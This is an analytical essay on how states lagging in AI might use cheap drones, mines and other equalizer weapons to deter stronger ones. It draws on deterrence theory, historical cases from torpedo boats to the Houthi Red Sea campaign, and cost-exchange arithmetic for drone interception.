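# Cheap drones, cyber attack and mass-casualty weapons as equalizers for states behind in AI

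## What a weaker state's cheap weapon has to achieve

Some states trail others badly in artificial intelligence (AI), aircraft, satellites and money, and most of them will not catch up soon. They may still be able to buy an equalizer, a weapon or method that lets a state with far fewer resources stop a stronger state from achieving its aim or make that aim not worth pursuing. The main candidates, which otherwise have little in common, are cheap drones and sea mines, cyber attack, and biological, chemical and small nuclear arsenals.

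In a hypothetical case, a leading state, meaning one ahead in both AI and overall military power, wants to take a port from a smaller neighbour. Its satellites photograph the neighbour's territory all day, its AI models sort the pictures, and its aircraft would control the sky within a week. The neighbour has almost no air force, but it has twenty thousand one-way attack drones, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly into their targets and explode. It keeps them in lorries, barns and shipping containers, and its government has threatened to launch them at the leading state's refineries and power stations if the invasion comes. The drones could not hold the port against an invasion, so the threat of using them has to give the leading state a reason not to invade.

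A stronger state that wants a weaker state's port would hold back if it expected to lose more to the drones than the port is worth to it. Strategists call such a loss an unacceptable cost. Showing that the drones would do damage is therefore not enough to show that they would deter an attack.

### Hurting, stopping and deterring

Four terms keep these claims apart, and the Vietnam War supplies examples of most of them.

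Denial means preventing an attacker from achieving its aim by force. North Vietnam attempted it by using fighter aircraft, radar and surface-to-air missiles to keep American bombers from destroying their targets. Punishment means hurting something the attacker values, whether or not this stops its forces. Germany's bombing of London in the Second World War was punishment. In the invented case, using drones to sink the landing ships is denial, and using them to burn refineries is punishment.

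Those two methods can serve two purposes, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence means dissuading a state from starting something. According to Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, American leaders kept the war in Vietnam limited because they thought heavier force might bring China in and lead to a third world war. Compellence means making a state stop or reverse something it has already begun. The United States tried this with Rolling Thunder, its 1965 to 1968 bombing campaign, which was supposed to hurt North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the guerrillas in the South. Arreguín-Toft writes that the North Vietnamese feared and hated the bombing but never considered changing their war aims because of it. Similarly, Paul (1994), in the preface to *Asymmetric Conflicts*, took Iraq's willingness to absorb enormous damage in its war with an American-led coalition as evidence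 of how little coercion can do against a determined opponent.

In both cases, a very strong state failed despite using far more explosive than any weaker state could send back. This suggests that a weaker government would struggle to end an invasion by hitting the invader's cities. Deterring an invasion is probably easier, since a leader who has not yet attacked can drop the idea without admitting defeat.

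### When the leading state holds back

A leader who calculated coolly would hold back when

G < s × t × w × D

G is the gain the leading state expects from attacking, after the ordinary costs of fighting. D is the damage it would suffer if every one of the weaker state's weapons arrived. The remaining terms are fractions that cut D down to what the leading state should really expect:

- s is the share of the weapons that survive its first strike.
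- t is the share of the survivors that get through its defences.
- w is the chance that the weaker state would use them.

Now put invented numbers on the port. Suppose that all twenty thousand drones together could do $500 billion of damage, that half of them survive the first strike, that a fifth of those get through, and that there is an 80% chance of the weaker state's government giving the order. Then

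0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $500 billion = $40 billion.

A weapon can do great damage and still fail to deter an attack. If a weaker state's drones can do $50 billion of damage, they deter a leading state that expects to gain $30 billion from attacking, but not one that expects to gain $60 billion. The second state would still come out $10 billion ahead if the drones were used.

Multiplying the fractions leaves only 8% of the threatened damage, and a single fraction near zero makes the whole threat ineffective, however high the others are. If AI helped a leading state find launchers and shoot down drones, it might halve both s and t, which would reduce the $40 billion to $10 billion. The price of a drone is not part of the condition. A low price helps indirectly, because the same budget buys more drones to hide in more barns and more to send against the defences at once.

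Denial lowers G. Suppose the port is worth $100 billion, the leading state sees a 90% chance of taking it, and the ordinary costs of the war come to $20 billion. G is then $70 billion, and the invasion goes ahead. If mines and drones at the harbour mouth cut that chance to 50%, G falls to $30 billion, which is below the $40 billion of expected punishment. The same arsenal can therefore both lower G and raise the expected punishment, but a drone held in reserve to attack landing ships can't also be used against refineries.

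The condition is useful mainly for showing which quantity an argument is about, and it leaves out a lot as a prediction. It assumes that a tenth of the weapons does a tenth of the harm. But a few hits on a power grid might black out a city while the next hundred add little, and the damage from one nuclear warhead that gets through may already outweigh the value of any port. The condition also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a certain, moderate loss. Some leaders would give up a lot to avoid the disaster, and others would gamble, particularly if they were already losing. The condition also ignores who bears the damage, though a president will weigh the loss of refineries differently depending on whether supporters or opponents own them. Finally, it assumes that restraint makes the leading state safer, but that state gains nothing by waiting if it believes the drones are coming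 anyway.

Misperception may be the largest omission, because s, t and w affect deterrence only as the leading state estimates them. A weaker state can't deter an attack with weapons its opponent doesn't know about, but displaying its launchers makes them easier to find and bomb. The stronger side's estimates can also be very poor. Arreguín-Toft notes that American strategists in Vietnam assumed North Vietnam would give up after some level of casualties. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching this level would have meant something close to genocide. Arreguín-Toft also thinks that very strong states are especially prone to expect quick victories. Such a state overestimates G, and may attack when a better-informed government would not.

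### Unequal stakes and unequal strategies

One government may value a port at $30 billion while another would give everything it has to keep it. The best-known account of that difference is Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). Mack observed that France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of fifteen thousand. By 1954 it had nearly two hundred thousand troops there and had to leave. The United States later sent half a million and left too. Neither country had run out of soldiers. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population.

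Mack argues that because the Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States, the war was necessarily limited for the outside power, while for the Vietnamese it was total. A government whose survival is not at stake has to justify using money and young men for the war rather than for other purposes, and its opponents at home grow stronger as spending and casualties mount. The insurgents don't have to destroy its army if they can last until the government is politically unable to continue. Only 3% of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, but the battle left the French government unable to send more troops.

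Mack gives reasons to think that, in the condition, G is often small for the strong and w is high for the weak, because a state facing occupation has little left to protect by holding back its weapons. His cases don't show deterrence, though, because France and the United States did attack. They stayed for years before the weaker side, after terrible losses of its own, forced them to leave.

Mack's argument is also hard to apply to drones because it depends on the stronger country being safe at home. Drone attacks on its refineries would end that safety, and Mack argued that internal divisions shrink when both sides believe they are fighting for survival. German bombing stiffened British resolve, and drone attacks heavy enough to matter might similarly turn a limited war into one the stronger country's public wants to win.

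Arreguín-Toft doubted that a state's size determines its stake in a war. Strong states can convince themselves that they have a large stake in almost any conflict. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it had persuaded itself that its empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route past the Cape, and that the route depended on beating the Boers.

He emphasized strategy instead. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect approach attacks its will to fight. The weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, which includes attacks on civilians and strategic bombing that accepts civilian deaths for no military purpose. When both sides choose the same approach, the stronger side keeps its advantage and should win quickly. When they choose opposite approaches,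 the war drags on, and the delay wears down the strong side's political will, as Mack described.

To test this, Arreguín-Toft examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying population by armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere. Weaker sides won nearly 30% of these wars. Stronger sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weaker sides won 63% of those in which the two sides used opposite approaches. The opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 for the same-approach wars. In his 2005 book of the same title, the weaker side's share of victories rises every half-century, from 11.8% in 1800–49 to 20.5%, 34.9% and then 51.2% in 1950–99.

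The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so the weak side's "wins" include wars it did not win outright. That definition suits the question of whether a weaker state can frustrate a stronger one. The article also counts Japan's defeat of China in 1895 as a loss for the strong side, because China had so many people. *The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that gross totals of this kind exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries, and that subtracting what a state must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people better predicts who wins great-power wars.

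Strategy also explains only part of the trend. The share of cases in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. At the article's win rates, that shift should have raised the weaker side's success rate from about 26% to about 33%. In the book's figures, the success rate more than quadrupled, so something else contributed, perhaps nationalism or the spread of modern small arms.

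Selection bias is a serious problem for all these percentages. Souva (2007), reviewing the book, points out that military strategies aren't chosen at random, since geography, technology, the type of regime and the leader all influence the choice. If a people with mountains and a loyal countryside takes up guerrilla warfare and wins, the mountains may be the reason. A government on a flat coast could copy the strategy and fall far short of the 63%. The problem is worse for deterrence, because the data include only wars that averaged at least a thousand battle deaths a year. They leave out strong states that decided not to attack because of the likely losses, and weak states that gave in without a fight. Weaker sides could win 30% of the wars that happen whether their weapons prevented most attacks or none.

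Weaker states also start wars. Paul examined six cases and rated four influences on the decision: the state's strategic calculations, short-term changes in its offensive capability, its great-power alliances and its domestic power structure. The calculations mattered most, and they usually rested on a plan to seize something limited and present the stronger opponent with a fait accompli. This plan appeals to the weaker state because it leaves compellence to the stronger one, which must decide whether reversing the loss is worth a war. Egypt attacked Israel with limited aims in 1973. Japan also tried a limited-aims attack at Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the United States chose to fight.

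Paul's second factor applies directly to cheap weapons. A state that has just acquired an effective one may feel that it should act before its opponent finds a counter. An equalizer can therefore make its owner bolder as well as safer, and a nervous leading state may take that as a reason to strike early.

### What being behind in AI can mean

A state can lag in AI in several ways, and lagging in one does not necessarily mean lagging in the others. The most familiar is having weaker models, which recognise targets less reliably or plan less well. A state can narrow this gap by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, which is about insurgents more than states, warns that such models may perform poorly in combat, where good performance may require specialised training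 data that nobody publishes.

A state may instead have a good model but too few chips and data centres to run it widely. A downloaded model might guide a single drone well, but searching a continuous stream of satellite and drone video for hidden launchers is a much larger task. The same article suggests that the need for storage and analysis infrastructure may favour regular forces over insurgents in this kind of search.

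An army with excellent models may also be slow to use them in its weapons because of procurement rules, legal review or reluctance to accept mistakes. The weaker side may be ahead here. According to the article, fighters who accept error rates that no car company would tolerate can field crude autonomous weapons early, while liberal democracies may hesitate.

The size of a lead in any of these matters less if returns diminish, so that spending ten times as much produces less than ten times the effect. Small nuclear arsenals partly illustrate this, since the first few warheads provide much of the deterrence. Georgetown Security Studies Review doubts that returns on autonomous drones diminish nearly as fast, and leaves open whether twenty drones in a firefight are worth ten times as much as one.

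## Earlier equalizers and how stronger states answered them

Weaker powers used cheap weapons against stronger ones long before drones existed. A common objection is that such weapons give only a temporary advantage, because the stronger side spends heavily and finds a counter. Torpedo boats, anti-aircraft missiles, roadside bombs and the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea are rough tests of that objection.

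### Torpedo boats and sea mines

In the 1880s France had the world's second-largest navy but little hope of matching Britain's battleships. A group of French naval thinkers known as the Jeune École, or Young School, proposed that France stop trying to match them. Instead, small, fast boats would attack British battleships with self-propelled torpedoes, invented in the 1860s, while other ships raided British trade.

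Torpedo boats were much cheaper than battleships. Even HMS Havock, a larger British vessel of the 1890s, cost £36,526, while a British battleship of those years cost around £900,000. A navy could therefore buy at least twenty-five torpedo boats for the price of one battleship, and a large group of them might overwhelm the battleship's guns and sink it.

In France, torpedo boats mainly affected naval spending. Admiral Théophile Aube, who supported the Jeune École, became navy minister in January 1886 and temporarily halted work on several battleships. France and Britain did not go to war, so the plan was never tested. Better evidence came from Chile's civil war of 1891, in which two small warships sank the ironclad Blanco Encalada with a torpedo.

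Britain ordered its first torpedo-boat destroyers in 1892, after an earlier type of gunboat had proved too slow to catch torpedo boats. Havock, the first to arrive, entered service in January 1894, eight years after Aube took office. It could reach 27 knots and carried both guns to destroy torpedo boats and its own torpedoes. By the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, destroyers had replaced torpedo boats for attacking big ships, and France had gone back to building battleships.

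The destroyer was an unusually cheap counter, since it cost a small fraction of what it protected. But torpedoes, mines and submarines still made it dangerous to wait outside an enemy's harbour, so in the First World War Britain blockaded Germany from a distance.

Sea mines gave a weaker state a much clearer success at the Dardanelles, the strait that leads from the Aegean towards Istanbul. In March 1915 a small Ottoman ship, the Nusret, laid about two dozen mines in a bay where Allied warships had been turning during their bombardments. Ten days later a British and French fleet tried to force its way through. Mines sank three battleships and badly damaged a battlecruiser. One of the three, the French Bouvet, sank within minutes, killing more than six hundred men.

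The Allies could already sweep mines, but their sweepers were mostly fishing trawlers, and Ottoman shore guns drove them off. The minefields kept the battleships from getting close enough to destroy the guns. The Allies gave up on forcing the strait with ships alone and landed an army at Gallipoli in April, but had withdrawn it by January 1916 after heavy losses. The strait stayed closed to their surface fleet until the armistice of 1918. This denial lasted the whole war because the mines and guns protected each other in a narrow channel, and the same mines would have achieved far less in open water.

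### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

In 1986 the United States began giving Stinger missiles to the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. A Stinger homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine, and one soldier can carry and fire it. Military Machine, a website about weapons, lists its price as about $38,000.

The Stinger missile threatened the helicopters the Soviet campaign depended on. *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023) compares this dependence with American reliance on helicopters in Vietnam. In Afghanistan, the Mi-24 gunship protected both regular troops and special forces in the mountains. According to *Soviet intervention in Afghanistan* (2023), the Soviet force lost 113 aeroplanes and 333 helicopters. These losses span more than nine years of war, and the guerrillas had Stingers for only the last two and a half, so other weapons and accidents must explain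 many of them.

Soviet crews responded by dropping flares to decoy the missiles, shielding their engine exhausts, flying more often at night and staying higher. These measures needed no new aircraft, and crews could adopt them within months. However, pilots who stay high bomb less accurately and give ground troops less help, so guerrillas could benefit from the missiles even without firing them.

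People still argue about whether the Stinger missile drove the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan. According to The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015), many former American Cold War hawks are convinced that it did. The main problem with this view is that Soviet leaders wanted to leave before the missile arrived. They began looking for a way out soon after they sent troops in December 1979, and they were making serious diplomatic approaches by 1983. They stayed largely because they feared that failure would damage their standing in the communist world. Mikhail Gorbachev pursued a settlement harder after taking power in 1985, more than a year before the first Stingers arrived. In November 1986, when the guerrillas had been firing them for only about seven weeks, the Soviet leadership set a goal of leaving within two years.

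Halliday's *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war* draws on declassified Soviet documents and interviews with former officials to describe a protracted decision that reflected several considerations. Soviet forces were still secure in their positions when the settlement came in 1988, so the guerrillas had not defeated them in the field.

The claim that the Stinger, a $38,000 missile, forced the Soviets out of Afghanistan is harder to defend than the much weaker claim that it added to the pressure to leave. Gorbachev's government already wanted to withdraw, but earlier Soviet leaders had also wanted to and had not managed it. By making air support riskier, the missiles may have weakened Soviet hopes that one more offensive would bring better terms.

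### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

After the American-led invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, insurgents turned to the improvised explosive device (IED), a home-made bomb often buried beside a road. Insurgents built these bombs from materials such as old artillery shells and fertilizer, for a tiny fraction of the price of the vehicles the bombs destroyed. IEDs made driving dangerous for the occupying troops, who had to do it every day.

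At a hearing in 2007 or 2008, members of the U.S. House heard that IEDs had caused more than half of American deaths from enemy action in Iraq. Defense News (2016) gives a similar share for the dead and wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan combined.

General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, called for an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project to counter IEDs. A twelve-man Army task force grew into the Joint IED Defeat Organization, with a staff of about 3,600, and by the time of the House hearing Congress had provided nearly $14 billion. American troops began jamming the radio signals that insurgents used to set off bombs, and insurgents switched to wires and pressure plates.

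Much of the Pentagon's spending on countering IEDs achieved little. The Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms* cites a government audit that found the Pentagon had run more than 1,300 counter-IED projects without any ready way to tell whether they met their goals. The Center also describes a cancelled scheme to destroy buried bombs with artificial lightning.

The most expensive countermeasure was the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), a truck that sits high off the ground and has a V-shaped hull to deflect blasts to the sides. Defense News puts spending on MRAPs at nearly $50 billion over a decade, in addition to more than $19 billion for counter-IED and bomb-disposal equipment.

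The bombs did become less deadly. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2011) estimates that insurgents in Iraq used 48 bombs for every soldier they killed in 2006, 49 in 2007 and 79 in 2008. It credits the MRAP trucks and troops' growing skill at finding bombs. But American reinforcements and new alliances with Sunni tribes were weakening the insurgency at the same time, so the trucks probably don't explain the whole change. *The MRAP*, a military study, found proportionately fewer deaths among soldiers who rode in the trucks. It also concluded that they protected against mines no better than older techniques had, and that the casualty data were too unreliable for a firm verdict.

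Even a real improvement left the insurgents' costs low. If each bomb cost $1,000, an invented figure, killing one soldier would have taken $48,000 worth of bombs in 2006 and $79,000 worth in 2008. That 65% increase is large, but $79,000 is still a small sum for an organised insurgency.

*How the IED Won*, in War on the Rocks, says the Joint IED Defeat Organization never expected to eliminate the bombs. It wanted to make them so costly and risky that insurgents would turn to something else. The insurgents kept using them, and the article argues that the bombs gradually weakened the United States' ability to sustain its commitment. That fits Mack's account of how opposition at home grows with casualties, though nobody can separate the bombs' effect from everything else that made these wars unpopular. By 2011 American deaths from IEDs in Iraq had fallen to a handful, and American troops left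 Iraq that December, while in Afghanistan the Taliban outlasted them.

### The Houthi campaign in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement whose main foreign sponsor is Iran, govern Sanaa and much of north-western Yemen. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships in protest at Israel's war in Gaza. Their weapons included one-way attack drones, ballistic and cruise missiles, and small boats packed with explosives. Iranian help makes it hard to say what these weapons cost the Houthis themselves. As the Jeune École had proposed, they attacked trade, in this case the shipping that passes through the Bab el-Mandeb strait on its way to and from the Suez Canal.

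*Suez Canal Traffic Stalls at 60% Below Normal* (Schuler, 2026) cites a count by Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, of 99 attacks and hijackings up to September 2025. ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflicts, counted at least 176 ships targeted in the first year and a half. The Houthis claim 228. The counts probably differ partly because only some include attempts that missed. *Houthis Release a Threatening Reminder of Red Sea Strike Capabilities* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports four ships sunk and at least 18 seafarers killed.

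Shipowners avoided one of the world's busiest sea routes because of the risk of attack, although only four ships sank in almost two years. Schuler reports that from January 2024, quarterly tonnage through Suez was 51–64% below its 2023 level. Container lines stopped using the route almost entirely. Before the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, insurers were charging 0.5% of a ship's value for war risk, or $500,000 for a $100 million ship, and many owners preferred to sail around Africa.

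The United States organised a naval defence of shipping and bombed Yemen, most heavily between mid-March and early May 2025. Less than three weeks into that campaign, CNN's *US Military Offensive Against Houthis in Yemen Nears $1 Billion* (2025) reported that the strikes had had a limited effect on the Houthis' capabilities. Bilmes (2025), writing for Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates that two years of American operations in the wider region cost $9.65–12.07 billion. That total includes operations against Iran, among them the 2025 strike on its nuclear sites, so it overstates the cost of fighting the Houthis.

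In May 2025 Oman brokered a deal in which the United States stopped bombing the Houthis and they stopped targeting American ships. The Media Line's *Houthi Sea Drones Sink 2 Cargo Ships, Shatter Red Sea Truce* reports that the deal never covered ships with links to Israel. In July the Houthis sank two such ships within days of each other. They announced a halt only in November, after the Gaza ceasefire, and warned that they would resume attacks if Israel resumed fighting. American bombing may have made American ships safer, but it didn't reopen the Red Sea to everyone else. In the first week of 2026, more than three months after the last attack, Suez traffic was still 60% below its level in the same week of 2023.

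The campaign resumed on 20 July 2026, nearly five months into the Iran war, when the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi shipping. By 24 August they claimed to have targeted at least nine vessels. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) lists four attacks that officials, a shipping company or a ship's master confirmed. An attack on the cargo ship Tihamah killed four crew members and two rescuers, according to Yemeni officials cited in Reuters' *Four crew, two rescuers killed in Red Sea attack* (2026).

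In September, as Houthi troops advanced along the coast towards the strait, Saudi Arabia asked President Donald Trump to bomb them. He ordered preparations but held off while crews were loading the aircraft, according to a New York Times account relayed in Digi24's *Arabia Saudită cere intervenția SUA împotriva houthiților*. Ynet's *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026) reports that the Houthis, meanwhile, promised to respect the 2025 ceasefire and spare American ships but reserved the right to attack Saudi ones.

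Trump was about to attack but held back, and deterrence by Houthi weapons was at most one of the reasons. Most of his close advisers opposed joining the fight, especially with American forces already under strain from the war with Iran. The Houthis' promise to spare American ships also reduced what the United States could gain by attacking. Saudi Arabia, which had no such promise, did bomb the Houthis. The United States helped it choose targets but reportedly declined to join the fighting, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Reports Attack South of Bab el-Mandeb*.

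Choosing targets narrowly has also let some trade recover. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) reports that in early October container capacity through Suez passed half its 2023 level for the first time since the attacks began, after averaging 11% of that level from February 2024 to mid-2026. But Gulf News' *Bab al-Mandab ship traffic shows signs of recovery* (2026) reports that total traffic through Bab el-Mandeb in early November was still below its level before the July embargo. Daily Sabah's *Yemen govt forces' retreat leaves Bab el-Mandeb control to Houthis* reports that Yemeni government forces withdrew from the area overlooking the strait later that month, leaving the Houthis in control. Three years after the first attacks, a ship's safety there still depends heavily on whether the Houthis regard it as Saudi.

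### Are equalizers temporary?

The torpedo boat is the best evidence that stronger states can counter an equalizer, but it is a special case, because Britain found its answer in peacetime. French torpedoes killed no British sailors in the eight years between Aube's appointment and Havock's first voyage, so the Royal Navy had time to try a design that failed. The United States also took years to protect its troops from roadside bombs, and by then thousands had died and the public had turned against the war in Iraq. A counter that arrives after the stronger side has lost patience may save lives, but it can't achieve the war's original aim.

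Counters usually cost far more than the weapon because they have to protect every truck or merchant ship, while the attacker needs to hit only one. Destroyers and flares were cheaper because they protected a few very valuable targets. The delay matters more to a rich state than the price, since the United States could afford the MRAPs and still left Afghanistan without achieving its aim.

Weapons also tend to stay in use after opponents develop countermeasures. Armies still buy shoulder-fired missiles, and navies have kept torpedoes and mines. The weaker side loses the early advantage of facing an opponent that does not know how to respond, and each hit then takes more effort. In a narrow strait, that early period can last as long as the war, as it did at the Dardanelles.

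Four famous cases are too few and too selective to show how often equalizers work or how long they last. Historians write about the Stinger because it frightened a superpower, and they write much less about cheap weapons that failed in their first month. Equalizers as a whole are therefore probably weaker and shorter-lived than these examples suggest.

For a state that wants to prevent a war, the torpedo boat is the most worrying of the four. An insurgent's weapon has to work only until the other side withdraws, but a deterrent has to work for as long as the stronger state might attack. That could be decades of peace in which the stronger state can look for a counter. A government that stockpiles one model of drone and relies on it for twenty years is taking the same risk Aube took with the torpedo boat. To keep deterring an attack, it would have to keep changing the weapon as counters appear.

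## The cost of attack against the cost of defence

A one-way attack drone can help its owner without reaching its target, because the defender has to use up munitions to stop it. If enough drones come, the defender may run out of interceptors (the missiles and drones that destroy incoming weapons), and much of what the attacker launches after that will get through.

### How cheap drones use up a defence

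The defender first has to detect the drone. Iran's Shahed-136 is smaller and slower than a ballistic missile and flies far lower, so radar operators need special settings to tell it apart from birds and buildings. The Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* reports that some defenders also listen for its engine, which sounds like a lawnmower. The Gulf states had prepared mainly for ballistic missiles and seem to have been unready for the drones Iran launched at them in 2026.

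The defender then picks an interceptor, ideally the cheapest one that can reach the drone in time. The Gulf states mostly sent fighter aircraft. An F-16 costs more than $25,000 an hour to fly and carries only enough shells to fire its gun for about five seconds. Shaheds are also so slow that inexperienced pilots overshoot them. A pilot can fire a missile from further away, but a Sidewinder, a common air-to-air missile, costs around $485,000. The Gulf states saved their American-made Patriot missiles, at nearly $4 million each, for drones that everything else had missed.

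Crews normally fire two interceptors at a ballistic missile. Colonel Yurii Ihnat of Ukraine's air force said Ukrainian crews had started firing only one because they could not spare a second, according to a New York Times report relayed by the partisan Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda in *ПВО на Украине работает по особому принципу*. A crew can save interceptors by waiting to see whether the first one hits, but only if it detected the missile early enough.

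Each interceptor fired comes out of a stock that factories refill slowly. Suppose a state had 2,200 Patriot interceptors, about as many modern ones as the United States had before the Iran war, and fired two at each drone. An attacker could empty that stock with 1,100 drones, costing $38.5 million at $35,000 each. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3s, the current Patriot interceptor, in 2025, a company record according to The Indian Express' *Why Iran’s cheap drones are costing the US millions to neutralise*. At that rate, replacing the stock would take about three and a half years.

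Ukraine turned to cheap interceptor drones because Russia's nightly waves of Shahed drones were using up Western missiles faster than allies could replace them, according to *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026).

### The cost-exchange ratio and the cost per hit

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. If a is the price of the drone, c the price of an interceptor and n the number of interceptors fired at each drone, then

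cost-exchange ratio = n × c / a

Above 1, the defender is spending more than the attacker. The attacker may care more about what it pays for each drone that gets through:

attacker's cost per hit = a / (1 − i)

If the defender intercepts 90% of drones, the attacker has to launch ten on average to land one, so each hit costs ten times the price of a drone. At 95% it costs twenty times as much as a drone, and at 99% a hundred times as much.

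Suppose a weaker state launches 1,000 drones at $35,000 each, for a total of $35 million, and the defender stops 90% of them. The hundred that get through have cost $350,000 apiece. If the defender fired one $4 million Patriot at each drone, it spent $4 billion, or about 114 times what the attacker spent. If it instead sent up one $15,000 interceptor drone for each, it spent $15 million, or about 0.4 times as much. (Some of those interceptors missed. Spreading their cost over the 900 drones actually stopped would raise both ratios by a ninth.)

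The result depends heavily on the price of the attacking drone, which outsiders can only estimate. If a Shahed cost $7,000, far below the usual estimates, the same attack would cost $7 million, or $70,000 per hit, and the defender's cost ratio would be five times worse.

| Fired at each drone | Ratio if the drone costs $35,000 | Ratio if the drone costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot | 114 to 1 | 571 to 1 |
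| Two Patriots | 229 to 1 | 1,143 to 1 |
| One $15,000 interceptor drone | 0.4 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Two $15,000 interceptor drones | 0.9 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |

A defender can send two interceptor drones against a $35,000 drone and still spend less than the attacker, but a third would make the defence more expensive than the attack. Against a $7,000 drone, even one interceptor costs more than the target. To spend less than the attacker, the defender would need an interceptor that costs less than $7,000, or less than $3,500 if it fires two.

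Spending more on interceptors can be worthwhile for the defender even if it worsens the cost ratio. If each interceptor drone has a 90% chance of hitting, even after an earlier one has missed, then firing two at every attacking drone stops 99% of them. The second interceptors cost another $15 million, but they reduce the attacker's hits from 100 to 10 and raise its cost per hit from $350,000 to $3.5 million. Real defenders gain less from a second shot, because the fog or speed that made the first interceptor miss often affects the second too.

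### What drones and interceptors cost

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that a Shahed-136 costs $20,000 to $50,000. The United States has copied it. The copy costs $35,000 and carries a 40-pound warhead about 500 miles, according to *Last Rounds?*, a CSIS review of American munitions after the first 39 days of the Iran war.

Most of the interceptors American forces had available cost much more than that. Raytheon's Coyote, a drone that destroys other drones, costs an estimated $126,500, or 3.6 times as much as a $35,000 drone. A Sidewinder missile costs $447,000 according to CSIS, about 13 times as much as the drone, and the longer-range AMRAAM missile costs $1.03 million, about 29 times as much. Arthur Erickson, who runs an American drone company, told the New York Times that the ratio was at best 10 to 1 and might reach 60 or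 70 to 1. His best case is too pessimistic, because the Coyote's ratio is 3.6 to 1.

Ukrainian designs are cheaper still. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor drone, told Fox News that it can build one for as little as $1,400, and Livingstone gives a price of about $1,000. At $1,400, a defender could send two Stings after even a $7,000 Shahed for 40% of what the attacker spent. *Iran war’s new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) lists two American interceptors, the Guardian and the basic version of the Bandit, at about $5,000. Press reports have put Merops, another American interceptor, at around $15,000, the price used in the worked example.

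The gap in production is at least as wide. Factories affiliated with Powerus, the Florida company behind the Guardian, make about 3,000 interceptor drones a month, according to the company, which hopes to reach 15,000 a month by mid-2027. The drones use commercial microchips and GPS modules. A PAC-3 takes around two years to build. In October 2026 the United States approved the sale of 500 PAC-3s to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, and Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky expects to wait several years for them. Cheap interceptors can't replace the PAC-3 against ballistic missiles, which are far too fast for a small drone to catch. Lockheed Martin plans a missile at about half the PAC-3's price, but doesn't expect to test it until 2028.

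### How many drones get through

The most detailed interception figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones that month and Ukraine shot down 4,859, or 75%. The number launched that month was about ten times the number of PAC-3s Lockheed Martin delivered in all of 2025.

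The monthly average combines very different rates for two kinds of Shahed. Ukraine stopped 89% of the ordinary propeller-driven ones but only 66% of a newer jet-powered kind. In the week of 22–28 November, it stopped 77.4% of the jet-powered drones, which made up nearly 60% of everything Russia launched, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. It also stopped 91% of the rest, though that figure includes decoys. One Ukrainian aviation expert, quoted in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), puts the rate for ordinary drones at 95–99%, higher than the General Staff's figures.

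The formula for cost per hit shows why Russia might want the jet-powered Shaheds even if they cost much more. At October's rates, each hit costs an attacker about nine times the price of an ordinary Shahed, or about three times the price of a jet-powered one. A jet could therefore cost up to three times as much as an ordinary Shahed and still cost less per hit. At late November's rates, it could cost up to two and a half times as much.

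Jet-powered drones also push Ukraine back towards expensive defences. According to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), operators of interceptor drones told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for them. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that fighter aircraft now do much of the intercepting. Ukraine is testing faster interceptor drones, some of which have already destroyed dozens of jet-powered drones. The Sting's low price helps only against drones it can catch. Its maker, Wild Hornets, claims it is 90% effective, up from about 70% in autumn 2025, but that figure dates from before jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers.

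The smaller drones Russia uses near the front vary widely in price. Its Molniya cost around $1,500 in May 2026 and its Lancet may cost up to $68,000, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). Ukraine says it shot down 7,225 of the 7,947 smaller drones that Russia launched in one week that autumn, or 91%. If both models got through equally often, Russia spent about $16,500 on Molniyas for each one that got through, and up to $750,000 on Lancets. The count covers only seven days. Ukraine has not said what it used to bring the drones down, so nobody can work out what the defence cost.

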